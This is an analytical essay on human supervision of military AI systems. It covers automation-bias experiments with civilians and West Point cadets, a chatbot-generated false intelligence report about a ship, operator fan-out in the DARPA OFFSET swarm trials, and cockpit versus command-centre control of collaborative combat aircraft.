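*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question, a survey of 9,000 adults from the general public, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used a guide to identifying features to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were obscured and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

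Participants first gave their own answer, then received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong. The survey attributed it to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said this adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Horowitz and Kahn used these eight combinations, plus a ninth condition without advice, to measure how often people changed their answer and for which adviser.

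Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI. The score combined two quiz questions, how much the person had heard or read about AI, and experience with programming and applications that use AI. They expected people with almost no background to distrust the algorithm, people with a little to rely on it too much, and people with a lot to find a better balance. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

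The results had the predicted shape. In the statistical model, the probability of changing an answer after advice from the algorithm was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those around the average, and 16 per cent for those with the most. The estimate for the top of the scale is based on few people, since three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 out of 1, and only 25 of some 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

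A change of answer is also not necessarily a mistake. The advice was right about half the time, so a person who switched less often may have resisted bad advice or ignored good advice. Horowitz and Kahn offer some evidence on this in an appendix. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with a greater background in AI used the algorithm better, with accuracy rising from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as background increased.

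Skill at the task seems to have mattered about as much as knowledge of AI. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after the algorithm's advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. The best performers also paid more attention to whether developers had finished testing the algorithm. But most participants were not good at the task. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. People who can hardly tell the aircraft apart have good reason to consider advice.

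### The West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger, and looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where everyone had enough visual information to check the advice.

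Across all trials, including those in which the algorithm's advice was right, the cadets accepted wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. In a model restricted to wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still under test, while the civilians made almost no distinction. A supervisor should likewise ask how well a system has been tested.

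Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. These figures are hard to believe as they stand, because only about half of the trials can have had correct advice. The cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes trials in which a cadet's first answer was already right and needed no change. If so, we can infer little from it about whether the cadets distrusted the algorithm.

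It is not clear why the cadets did better. They scored higher on knowledge of AI, which West Point teaches them about, but general background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. That analysis could detect only a steady rise or fall, so it does not rule out the earlier hump-shaped pattern. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, but practice scores did not predict the errors either. They were all at one American academy and took part three years later than the civilians, after chatbots had become familiar. Military training may have helped, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from those of selection, nationality or date.

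Cadets are also not serving officers. According to Kahn and colleagues, existing research on military samples finds that participants trust AI in theory and hold conservative views about its proper use. These findings are evidence more about attitudes than about performance at a console. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, officers in the other services and people in mid-career.

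Neither experiment measured whether people overlook a target because the software has not flagged it. Participants always gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while an operator usually sees the software's mark first. Hostile aircraft were not rare, nobody watched a screen for hours, and the adviser was wrong too often for anyone to get used to it being right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more errors of this kind with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A fielded recogniser that is usually right could therefore produce more automation bias than these experiments did. The experiments also tested general knowledge of AI, whereas Directive 3000.09 asks the services to teach operators about the mistakes of the particular recogniser they use.

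### Explanation displays

One option is to show the supervisor what produced the recogniser's score. A display might brighten the parts of the image that influenced the score most, or show the training pictures that most resemble the vehicle. If the bright area lies on the tanker's cylinder, the operator may guess that the software has mistaken the cylinder for a missile tube. Gaube and colleagues think effective oversight may require such transparency, along with a measure of the system's uncertainty.

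But the explanation usually comes from another calculation, which may misrepresent the one that produced the score. A bright patch also shows where the evidence lies but not whether it is good, and an operator who expects a launcher may see a reasonable explanation in almost any patch on the vehicle. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, adds that an explanation helps only if the user has grounds to trust it. He thinks a system that sometimes gives wrong explanations may lose more trust than one that leaves the judgement to the user, though he does not reject explanations altogether.

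According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, designs that make people check the output independently reduce automation bias most, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An operator with twenty seconds would probably gain more from seeing a second camera angle, or a map of where lorries usually park, than from a picture of the network's attention.

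The technical officer has more use for explanations, because she can study hundreds of them before the mission. If the bright areas are repeatedly on the snow around the vehicles, she has reason to distrust the test results. No single alert would have revealed that pattern. Explanations therefore seem more promising for testing than for helping someone decide about one vehicle.

### Supervisors as handlers

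The philosopher Wood proposes that people who work with opaque autonomous systems should think of themselves as handlers, like those who work with military dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind, but after long practice he knows what it does reliably and senses when it is likely to misbehave. Wood argues that people trust one another in a similar way, without seeing how the other person reaches a decision. Training matters as much as ability. A hunting retriever and a guide dog will both fetch an object, but the retriever is trained to do it at full speed and the guide dog to do it with care for the person it leads.

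The term "handler" is also meant to make responsibility clear. A handler who lets a dog off the leash in a crowd is responsible for what happens, even if the dog surprises him. Wood wants handlers to have technical expertise as well as familiarity. He concedes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an expert would, though they are no better at predicting what the animals will do. He excludes weapons that are too unpredictable for anyone to control their effects.

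The proposal fits Hawley's call for longer practice with difficult cases, and it identifies a need that general courses on AI leave out, familiarity with a particular recogniser. An operator who has watched one for months may know that it struggles at dusk, or with lorries seen from behind, before this appears in any report. He has one advantage over a dog handler, because every aircraft with the same software makes much the same mistakes and what he learns from one applies to the others.

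The comparison with a dog fails in other respects. An update can change the recogniser's behaviour between two missions, far more suddenly than a dog's habits change, and the operator's experience may then mislead him. A handler can see when his dog is nervous, but a recogniser can give a snowplough the same score as a tank. Most importantly, the handler sees whether the dog has found anything, while an operator who refuses an alert may never learn what the vehicle was. Months of practice without that feedback can make him more confident but no better at the task.

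A service that wants handlers would therefore have to keep operators with the same system, tell them afterwards which alerts were wrong, show them vehicles that the software missed, and give them new practice after each major update. Wood's argument is conceptual, and he offers no experiment showing that experienced handlers supervise a recogniser better than newcomers with a good list of its errors. Such a comparison would be fairly easy to run in a simulator.

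### A false report about a ship's cargo

Explanations and familiarity help only if the supervisor knows that the information came from software. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, people who prepared to act on a false intelligence report may not have known this. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote for CNN on 18 September that the report said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises the CNN article, aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the intelligence more closely.

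They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, and that the chatbot had misidentified the material. The analyst had then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. CNN relied on unnamed sources and could not establish what the ship carried or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

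This case involved a chatbot reading documents, so it is not evidence about the error rates of image recognisers. But if the account is right, the standard format removed a clue that readers needed. A recogniser's alert appears on a screen as an alert. Once somebody copies it into a target list as "launcher, grid reference, 0400", the entry omits the score, the threshold and the snow, and the next officer reads it as something a person saw. Each entry should record which software produced it, who checked it and what they checked it against.

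According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, some of CNN's sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, and one saw "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths. These are impressions, and nobody seems to have compared younger and older analysts. There was still time for a late check, which stopped the operation.

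### When there is no time to check

Sceptics argue that no amount of training will make review reliable once targets come too fast. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and 13,000 within a month, with help from Maven. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely done what it was programmed to do, but that the people behind it may be unable to keep up.

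The number of strikes does not by itself show how long anyone spent on a target. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, a targeting team of twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war of 2003. If a team of twenty had ten people on duty at any time and reviewed 1,000 targets a day, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's attention. That is enough to look at a recent picture but probably too little to find out who uses a building. This is only a rough estimate, because the real staffing of the Iran campaign may have been quite different.

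Reports about Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected combatants, also show how a focus on speed can distract from earlier decisions. Early accounts said that operators had only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the results reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, the most important act of supervision was choosing something like a confidence threshold, long before operators reviewed any names.

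The sceptics are hard to answer when a weapon fires within seconds. Suppose the four aircraft survey the thousand vehicles on the road in ten minutes, and the operator needs twelve seconds to check each alert. The 39 alerts of a normal night take him just under eight minutes, which he can manage if they do not come in bunches. In snow there are 78 alerts, which would take him more than fifteen minutes. To keep up, he would have to decide every 7.7 seconds without a pause, just when three quarters of the alerts are for civilian vehicles.

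Practice might cut his time from twelve seconds to ten, which is still too slow. The commander can help him more by raising the threshold, sending the aircraft along the road more slowly, requiring approval for every attack or giving him a second operator. Each option means missing more targets, taking more time or using more people. She has to choose among them before take-off, while the technical officer can still tell her how the snow will affect the number of alerts.

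## The DARPA swarm trials: how many vehicles one person can supervise

An operator who takes on another vehicle has less time for the others. The number of vehicles one person can supervise effectively at once is called *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich proposed it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* as a measure of how much of a person's attention a robot demands.

### The arithmetic of fan-out

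Fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can supervise, is the time a vehicle can work alone divided by the time each intervention takes, plus one. If a drone can work alone for nine minutes and each intervention takes one minute, the operator can help nine other drones before the first needs help again, so the fan-out is ten.

In practice a drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another or has not noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this delay to the formula:

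fan-out = time alone ÷ (intervention time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits two minutes before its one-minute intervention, the fan-out falls from ten to four (9 ÷ 3 + 1). The formula crudely treats waiting as if it used up the operator's time. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction.

Both versions of the formula assume that the vehicles are identical and work independently of one another. They also use averages, so they work best when requests for help are evenly spaced. Even then, ten drones would keep the operator busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time, a level this operator would reach with seven drones.

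Simultaneous failures violate the assumption of independence. If jamming deprives all ten drones of satellite navigation at once, the operator can help the first immediately. Each intervention still takes one minute on average, so the operator reaches the tenth drone only after nine minutes, by which time it may have hit a building. Vehicles that share software, a radio network and the weather are likely to fail together, just as several Reapers over the same battle tend to need their pilot at the same time.

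### Why people fall short of the formula

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waiting in a simulator. Twelve people, most of them officers or cadets, each supervised four aircraft attacking air defences. Each person used one of four displays, which ranged from a table of times to software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Waiting reduced the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. Operators' failure to notice that an aircraft needed attention accounted for 63 per cent of the delay in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones.

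The display that fired automatically had the smallest reduction. Another display warned of busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the aircraft. With only three people per display, the experiment cannot reliably rank the designs. It also measured delays, not whether people stopped attacks they should have stopped, so a higher fan-out does not necessarily mean better supervision.

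Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, explain why intervention time grows with the number of vehicles. The operator must work out which vehicle needs help, remember what it was doing, solve its problem and give it an order. The first two steps take longer with ten vehicles than with three. If they lengthen a one-minute intervention to two minutes, the fan-out drops from ten to between five and six, even without any waiting.

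Olsen and Wood also found that people left their robots alone for less time than the robots could have worked unaided. They stepped in when they saw a dead end ahead, or gave short, easy orders because they did not trust the robot with longer ones. Technical knowledge can therefore raise or lower a person's fan-out. A supervisor who knows that a drone will find its own way around a wall can leave it alone for longer, while one who knows that it cannot see power lines will watch it more closely.

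### One order for many vehicles

Engineers can increase the number of vehicles one person supervises by letting the operator give orders to groups. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that one person could handle between eight and twelve robots individually in earlier experiments. An operator who can handle ten drones individually could supervise 200 in ten groups of twenty, if each group needed no more attention than a single drone.

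This works only while the drones stay in their groups. If one drone in twenty also needs a minute of individual help every ten minutes, that adds ten minutes of work in the same period for an operator who is already fully occupied. The size of a swarm may therefore matter less than how often single vehicles need help, which depends partly on the type of vehicle. Julie Adams of Oregon State University told IEEE Spectrum that earlier research, which found that workload rose with the number of robots, had concentrated on ground vehicles. Ground vehicles have to deal with kerbs and other barriers that drones can often fly over.

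### The OFFSET exercises

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, tested group control in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme from 2017 to 2021. DARPA wanted swarms of up to 250 air and ground vehicles that could help troops in cities. Two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, each built a complete system and tested it at Army training sites designed to resemble towns. The last of six field exercises took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

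The Raytheon team used small quadcopters and wheeled rovers that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. The quadcopters had to land for a new battery after 10 to 20 minutes. Printed tags on walls and boxes represented fighters, civilians, bombs and pieces of intelligence. The vehicles read the tags with their cameras, and some tags could disable a vehicle over Bluetooth or be disabled themselves.

The *swarm commander*, as the team called the person in control, worked in a room with no view of the vehicles. A virtual-reality headset displayed the town as a three-dimensional model that the commander could enlarge and view from any side. Symbols showed each vehicle's type, equipment, battery level, radio link and current task. Rings marked the areas where a known threat could reach a vehicle, and a synthetic voice announced failed tasks.

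The commander held a controller in each hand, pointed at a building or an area and chose a prepared *tactic* from a menu, such as searching the outside of the building, sealing off an area or exploring indoors. For a search, software picked suitable vehicles nearby, and each planned its own route. Before a mission, the team combined tactics into a plan with several phases and tested it in simulation. The swarm typically gathered information first, then looked for an important target and secured it. The commander started each phase when conditions seemed right.

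The commander could not easily change the plan's structure once the mission had begun, and usually reacted to new information by ordering additional tactics. One commander said that running a plan was little work but caused a lot of anxiety at the start, because one wrong signal could have serious consequences. Much of the commanding was therefore done when the plan was written, and the planners had to foresee what the commander might need.

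### Measuring the commander's workload

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), who all belonged to the Raytheon team, report measurements from Fort Campbell and conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm. They studied two commanders over twelve shifts. Both commanders had helped to develop the system since 2017 and used its display for three to eight hours a week. Four of the shifts used simulated vehicles in a hotel conference room because it was raining.

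The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software used these data to score workload from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. The researchers had trained the software on people supervising a single simulated aircraft. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue.

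The software classified 377 of the 12,181 usable scores (3.1 per cent) as overload. Eight of the twelve shifts included some overload, and the longest period lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds. If a supervisor had twenty seconds to object to each of a weapon's attacks, a dozen could go ahead unexamined in that time.

The total could be too low or too high. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a fixed average for visual workload, which one commander considered the largest part of the job. The noise meter kept failing, and some shifts lack speech data. Stress also raises heart and breathing rates, which the software can wrongly count as physical effort. The study does not score how well the swarm carried out its missions, so it cannot show whether commanders made worse decisions when overloaded.

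The overall figure also hides large differences between shifts. The percentages below come from the study's counts.

| Shift | Commander | Vehicles available | Scores in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 3 p.m. | First | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November, morning | First | About 90 real, plus simulated ones | 0.5% |
| 16 November, morning | Second | 91 real, later 30 simulated as well | 7.7% |
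| 17 November, noon | Second | At different times, 81 real or up to 125 simulated | 6.1% |
| 18 November, morning | Second | 27 real | 2.3% |

The first commander was overloaded far more often with 26 simulated vehicles than with about 90 real ones. Missing speech data make the earlier shift's scores less reliable, but the rest of the record also suggests that the number of vehicles was not the main cause. On 17 November, the second commander's longest spell of overload came with 30 simulated vehicles, while the control software was malfunctioning. Later in that shift, the commander's scores stayed mostly normal with more than 100 simulated vehicles carrying out tasks.

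Both commanders said that choosing vehicles one by one increased their workload. The first felt "red lined" when they could not trust the automatic selection to separate real drones from simulated ones. They had to pick out the simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger colleagues standing near the real ones. On another occasion, the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, which the commander described as "flying blind".

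The commanders' technical knowledge helped them keep working when faults occurred. When the display failed to show a tactic on 17 November, the second commander repaired the display during the shift, and later restored missing position data by changing a communications setting. A soldier trained only to use the menus would probably have had to wait for an engineer. The study therefore shows what two developers could do with a system they knew thoroughly. An ordinary operator might manage fewer vehicles or need more help.

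### The people behind the ratio

The claim of a hundred vehicles also depends on how they are counted. After visitors left on 16 November, the second commander used 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated, over the rest of the shift, but they were not all moving at the same time. On the last day the team put 140 real vehicles in the launch area and later added 50 simulated ones. It used 110 of these 190, and two commanders divided the town between them. One said sharing the job reduced the workload, but the other said sharing increased it, partly because they had to tell each other what they were doing.

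On most shifts one person gave all the orders to the swarm, but many others kept it running. A colleague elsewhere in the command area ran the software that relayed the orders, and safety spotters watched the vehicles outside. Others changed batteries, and someone walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive drones that the tags had disabled. A team leader often told the commander which tactic to use. Adams and colleagues describe these jobs but do not say how many people did them.

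Taranta and colleagues, who worked for Northrop Grumman, reported an even higher ratio for the company's team, with one user controlling 174 vehicles at Fort Campbell, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. This is a maker's claim about its own product. The rival team's study lends it some support by listing 181 Northrop vehicles for a joint shift, but the list doesn't show how many of them one person controlled. Neither team reached DARPA's figure of 250 real vehicles in an official exercise. Taranta and colleagues blame logistics for their team's shortfall.

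They are more open than most makers about the staff. Their team had settled on five roles, based on how much responsibility one person could carry without becoming overloaded:

- The swarm commander sets the objectives and adapts the plan but does not control the vehicles.
- The swarm operator turns the plan into tactics and gives the orders, which in the Raytheon team was the job of the swarm commander.
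- The swarm health engineer watches the network and the vehicles and repairs faults remotely.
- The field operations officer organises launch, recovery, maintenance and safety.
- Field support staff recover the vehicles and prepare them to go out again.

With one person in each role, 174 vehicles come to about 35 per person. If there were ten field support staff, a figure invented here for illustration, the team would have fourteen people, or about twelve vehicles each. That is still far fewer people than one operator per drone would require, but far more than one person for all 174. Taranta and colleagues expect better vehicles to need less field support. They think the field officer's job exists partly because of the exercises' safety rules and short-lived batteries. The health engineer is harder to do without, because a larger swarm has more vehicles that can fail, and the operator has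 no time to find out why they did.

### When the swarm reports something false

The printed tags made supervision easier because a camera either reads a tag or does not. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a swarm that had to recognise real objects might make more errors and increase the commander's workload. The operator of four aircraft over a snowy road fell behind when each check took twelve seconds. At that rate, if 100 drones each reported one possible target every ten minutes, checking ten minutes of reports would take twenty minutes.

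The OFFSET commanders could not have checked targets by video either. The Raytheon team had tried live pictures in earlier exercises and found them of little use outdoors, because the image quality was poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. The vehicles had no connection inside buildings. Anyone who wants a person to examine the evidence for each attack will therefore have to limit how many vehicles look for targets at once, or add people who only check reports.

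A team in another DARPA competition met this problem with real recognition software. The competition sent robots underground to find objects and allowed each team one human supervisor. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes how the team designed its robots to need very little human help, but in the field they sometimes reported the wrong type of object or the wrong place, and the supervisor noticed the errors. The supervisor's workload increased substantially as the fleet grew, until modest improvements to the display reduced it. A better display may therefore let one person supervise more robots more easily than further autonomy would, at least while the robots still make mistakes that a person can spot.

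### Newer ratios

It is uncertain how far the swarms of 2025 and 2026 have improved on OFFSET. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and military operations, still gives at least one operator per vehicle as the baseline for military uncrewed aircraft, but that figure comes from a 2019 DARPA statement and does not show what armed forces do today. For the high end of vehicles per operator, the paper relies on Adams and colleagues, and it notes how often the commanders' workload crossed the threshold. Ukrainian units have used cooperating drones in combat, where jamming and losses make ratios from an exercise a poor guide.

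*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) concerns swarms whose size varies, as it would in battle when some vehicles are lost and others join. It cites studies of whether a person's earlier workload affects later performance. If it does, an operator who has just lost control of forty drones may not manage the remaining twenty as well as someone who started with twenty.

A maker who claims that one soldier can control 200 drones should say how many flew at the same time, how many were simulated, and how many people launched, repaired and recovered them. The maker should also report how often the soldier had to attend to an individual drone, and whether the soldier came from the development team or an ordinary unit.

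### Four ways to organise a swarm

How the vehicles coordinate also affects what a supervisor can do. In *Commanding the Swarm*, Scharre (2015) distinguishes four models of coordination. The first and last columns below follow his account, and the middle two are inferences from it.

| Model | What the supervisor can see | What the supervisor can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central: one planner gives each vehicle its task | The whole plan and every vehicle's task | Any single task | Needs a lot of bandwidth, and detailed plans can fail when conditions change fast |
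| Hierarchical: squad leaders, which may be software, direct the vehicles and take orders from above | The task and progress of each squad | The goals of a squad | Still has to send much data up and down |
| Consensus: vehicles vote or bid for tasks | The outcome, but not easily the reasons for it | Goals, priorities and the rules for bidding | May need several rounds to agree |
| Emergent: each vehicle reacts to its neighbours or surroundings, as birds in a flock do | The movement of the whole swarm | The rules of behaviour, mostly before launch | Individual actions are hard to predict |

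Real systems mix these models. In the Raytheon team's swarm, central software assigned the tasks, while the vehicles found their own routes. This gave the commander a detailed picture, but only while the single mobile-phone network connecting everything was working. Each time the team restarted the network, it also had to restart every vehicle. Northrop Grumman's team started with fixed Wi-Fi points, but large areas of the towns had no signal, so it switched to a network in which vehicles could connect directly to each other.

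In *Designing for Doctrine*, Captain Thomas Enloe, an Air Force engineer, argues for the emergent end of the range. He proposes drones that follow three simple rules for avoiding collisions, controlling their speed and staying near their neighbours. Each drone would navigate for itself, so the swarm could carry on after losing some members or its radio link. Enloe sees this as the proper form of decentralised execution and accepts that it may be less precise. His article is an opinion piece and contains no trial results.

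The loss of precision is easier to accept in a search than in an attack. If a flock of unarmed drones looks into one building twice and misses another, somebody can send them back. If the drones are armed, the commander has to judge before launch what the rules could lead them to attack, because he may be unable to correct an individual drone afterwards. Testers would then have to examine how the whole swarm behaves, including after losses, since they cannot tell from the rules for one drone what a hundred will do together. Central control makes it easier to foresee and stop a particular attack, but only while the link holds.

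Scharre also wants supervisors to learn when intervention helps and when it makes matters worse. When many drones took off together, they often blocked one another's routes, and commanders usually waited for the drones to resolve this themselves. But with visitors watching at Fort Campbell, the second commander stepped in early to get the swarm moving. In the first 35 minutes of that shift, 16 per cent of the workload scores were in overload, compared with 5 per cent for the rest of the shift. The early orders contributed to this, as did stress and the fast pace of launches.

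If one person can't supervise a whole swarm, Scharre suggests dividing the work, either by splitting the swarm into smaller ones or by giving each supervisor a different function. One person could look after the condition of the vehicles, another could set the goals, and a third could approve dangerous actions such as the use of force. Northrop Grumman's five roles cover the first two jobs. None is specifically responsible for approving attacks, but this mattered little in the exercise because printed tags represented the enemy.

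## Collaborative combat aircraft: control from the cockpit or from a command centre

The swarm commanders at Fort Campbell sat in a room and had no other job, but the US Air Force wants fighter pilots to direct uncrewed jets while flying and fighting in their own. These uncrewed jets, called *collaborative combat aircraft* (CCA), accompany crewed fighters such as the F-35 and carry missiles, sensors, decoys or jamming equipment into places where the Air Force would rather not risk a pilot. The first two models are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. The Air Force plans to have 500 CCA ready for combat by 2032 and 1,000 eventually, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.

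### What the software decides

A pilot directs a CCA by giving it tasks, such as searching an area or staying between her and an enemy. Its software works out the headings, speeds and turns.

The Air Force's statement on its first live-fire test, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (DVIDS, 2026), says that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. In the same statement, General Dale White, who oversees the programme, says the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both can be true if the pilot selects the target and the software does the rest, such as flying to a good launch position and passing the target's location to the missile. The aircraft would then be a semi-autonomous weapon system under Directive 3000.09. If the pilot specified only a type of target, it would be an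 autonomous one.

The statement gives no limit on the time the software may take between the pilot's decision and the launch. In one minute, a target jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 15 kilometres, and it may turn for home or answer a radio query it had not answered before. An approval therefore needs an expiry time. The Air Force also says that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". After a loss of link, this can only mean that the aircraft is following earlier orders.

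### Who gives the orders

Orders to collaborative combat aircraft could come from the pilot who leads the mission or from the command centre on the ground that plans each day's flights over a region. In CSIS's 2024 paper *Cockpit or Command Center*, Benjamin Jensen and three American colonels argue that the better choice depends on the mission.

The pilot reacts faster than a command centre. When two fighters approach each other at 300 metres per second each, the distance between them shrinks by 600 metres every second. The enemy gets 3 kilometres closer if the pilot takes five seconds to give her uncrewed aircraft an order, but 36 kilometres closer if she has to describe the situation to a command centre and wait a minute for an answer.

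The command centre can move aircraft between missions. Jensen and the colonels imagine a squadron of F-35s hunting enemy fighters with its CCAs when the centre learns of an attack on a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The centre could send the CCAs to defend it and let the F-35s carry on alone, at greater risk. The squadron's leader probably would not have known about the attack, and even if she had, she might not have given up her CCAs.

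A pilot also has less attention to spare than a controller at a desk. CSIS mentions a future group of 10 crewed fighters and 100 CCAs, or ten CCAs for each pilot. Some operators in earlier swarm experiments managed about as many robots individually, but without having to fly a jet at the same time. The Army has a similar problem in its helicopters. Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors* reports that Major General Cain Baker, who commands the centre, complained in October 2026 about cockpits with several iPads and data feeds. He wants drones that share what they see with one another and manoeuvre around a threat without calling the cockpit about every sighting, as the crews of scout helicopters used to do.

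### Three fictional campaigns

Jensen and the colonels work through the choice in an invented war against an enemy about as strong as the United States.

In the first campaign, the coalition fights for control of the air. Two F-35s each lead four CCAs, some with missiles and some with jammers, and meet more enemy aircraft than they expected. The leader orders the CCAs to jam and harass the enemy while the crewed fighters pull back to regroup. The situation changes too quickly for a distant headquarters to direct the CCAs, so the paper favours control from the cockpit. For defence against incoming aircraft and missiles, it favours control from a command centre or a radar aircraft, because somebody has to coordinate the CCAs with Patriot batteries and Aegis ships across a large area.

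The second campaign is interdiction, which means attacking supplies and reinforcements before they reach the front. An Army battery and a destroyer fire cruise missiles at a key target, and CCAs protect the missiles from enemy fighters. The command centre already coordinates the salvo, so it should direct the CCAs too. The paper makes an exception for missions that search an area for moving ground units, in which the pilot of one F-15 or F-35 would direct as many as ten CCAs.

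The third campaign is close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops. Enemy forces break out of a beachhead towards an airport, and a controller on the ground takes over the CCAs to stop them. He is closest to the fighting, and Jensen and his colleagues call his position a kind of cockpit. Being close helps only if he also has the evidence, which the controller in Uruzgan lacked.

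These scenarios are based on reasoning, not test results, and the enemy in them is abstract. They assume that both sides can still use satellites and computer networks, which favours the command centre. The paper calls for exercises and war games to test its conclusions. The scenarios are most useful for showing that no single arrangement suits every mission, and that control of an aircraft may have to pass from one controller to another during a flight.

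That change is itself a risk, because if the centre takes two CCAs from a pilot who is counting on them to cover her retreat, she may learn of it too late. In Uruzgan, the captain and the staff in Kandahar each had a plan that the other did not know about. A CCA should accept orders from only one person at a time, and the centre should have to tell the pilot before taking it from her.

The centre may also interfere too often, as senior commanders were already tempted to do when they could watch live drone video. In *Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 1*, McGeehan, a US Navy officer, traces this habit back to the telegraph. He describes company commanders in Vietnam fighting on the ground while their battalion, brigade, division and corps commanders circled above them in helicopters, each asking for an explanation on his own radio frequency.

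### What the trials have shown

The Air Force assigned its Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada to work out how to use CCAs. The unit had existed as a detachment since 2023 and became the equivalent of a squadron in June 2025. Slayton (2025), in *Air Force sets up new Experimental Operations Unit for Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, reports that the unit was to start with simulations. It would then check the results in flight, according to AVweb's *U.S. Air Force Activates Experimental Operations Unit*.

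In July 2026 the unit took YFQ-44As to Creech Air Force Base for a multi-day exercise in working from dispersed airfields. Airmen refuelled the aircraft, loaded them with inert missiles and launched them again, and the aircraft flew simulated missions near crewed aircraft, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit, said the purpose was to get the systems "into the hands of the warfighter". MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports that the Air Force's independent testers observed the exercise so that their data could inform fielding decisions earlier than usual.

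Hawley wanted experienced operators to try a weapon while engineers could still change it, and this exercise partly achieves that. But the Air Force awarded the first production contracts in June, a month before the exercise. Engineers can still rewrite the software, though changing the aircraft itself will cost more.

The clearest test of control from the cockpit came in October 2026, when an F-22 pilot directed one YFQ-44A. He sent broad instructions, and the aircraft's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. ExecutiveGov's account of the Air Force announcement does not mention how much of his attention this took or how often he had to correct the aircraft.

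Australia has put the supervisor aboard a radar aircraft, rather than in a fighter cockpit or a command centre on the ground. In June 2025 one operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a converted airliner with a large radar and a crew at consoles, directed two real MQ-28 Ghost Bats and a simulated one against an airborne target. In December 2025 an MQ-28 shot down a jet-powered target drone. The crew of an F/A-18F supplied sensor data, and the Wedgetail's crew authorised the shot. The operator does not have to fly the Wedgetail and is closer to the fight than someone at a ground headquarters, but an enemy will try hard to destroy the aircraft or drive it away. Boeing builds both the MQ-28 and the Wedgetail, so it has an interest in this arrangement.

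| Trial | Who directed the aircraft | Number directed |
|---|---|---|
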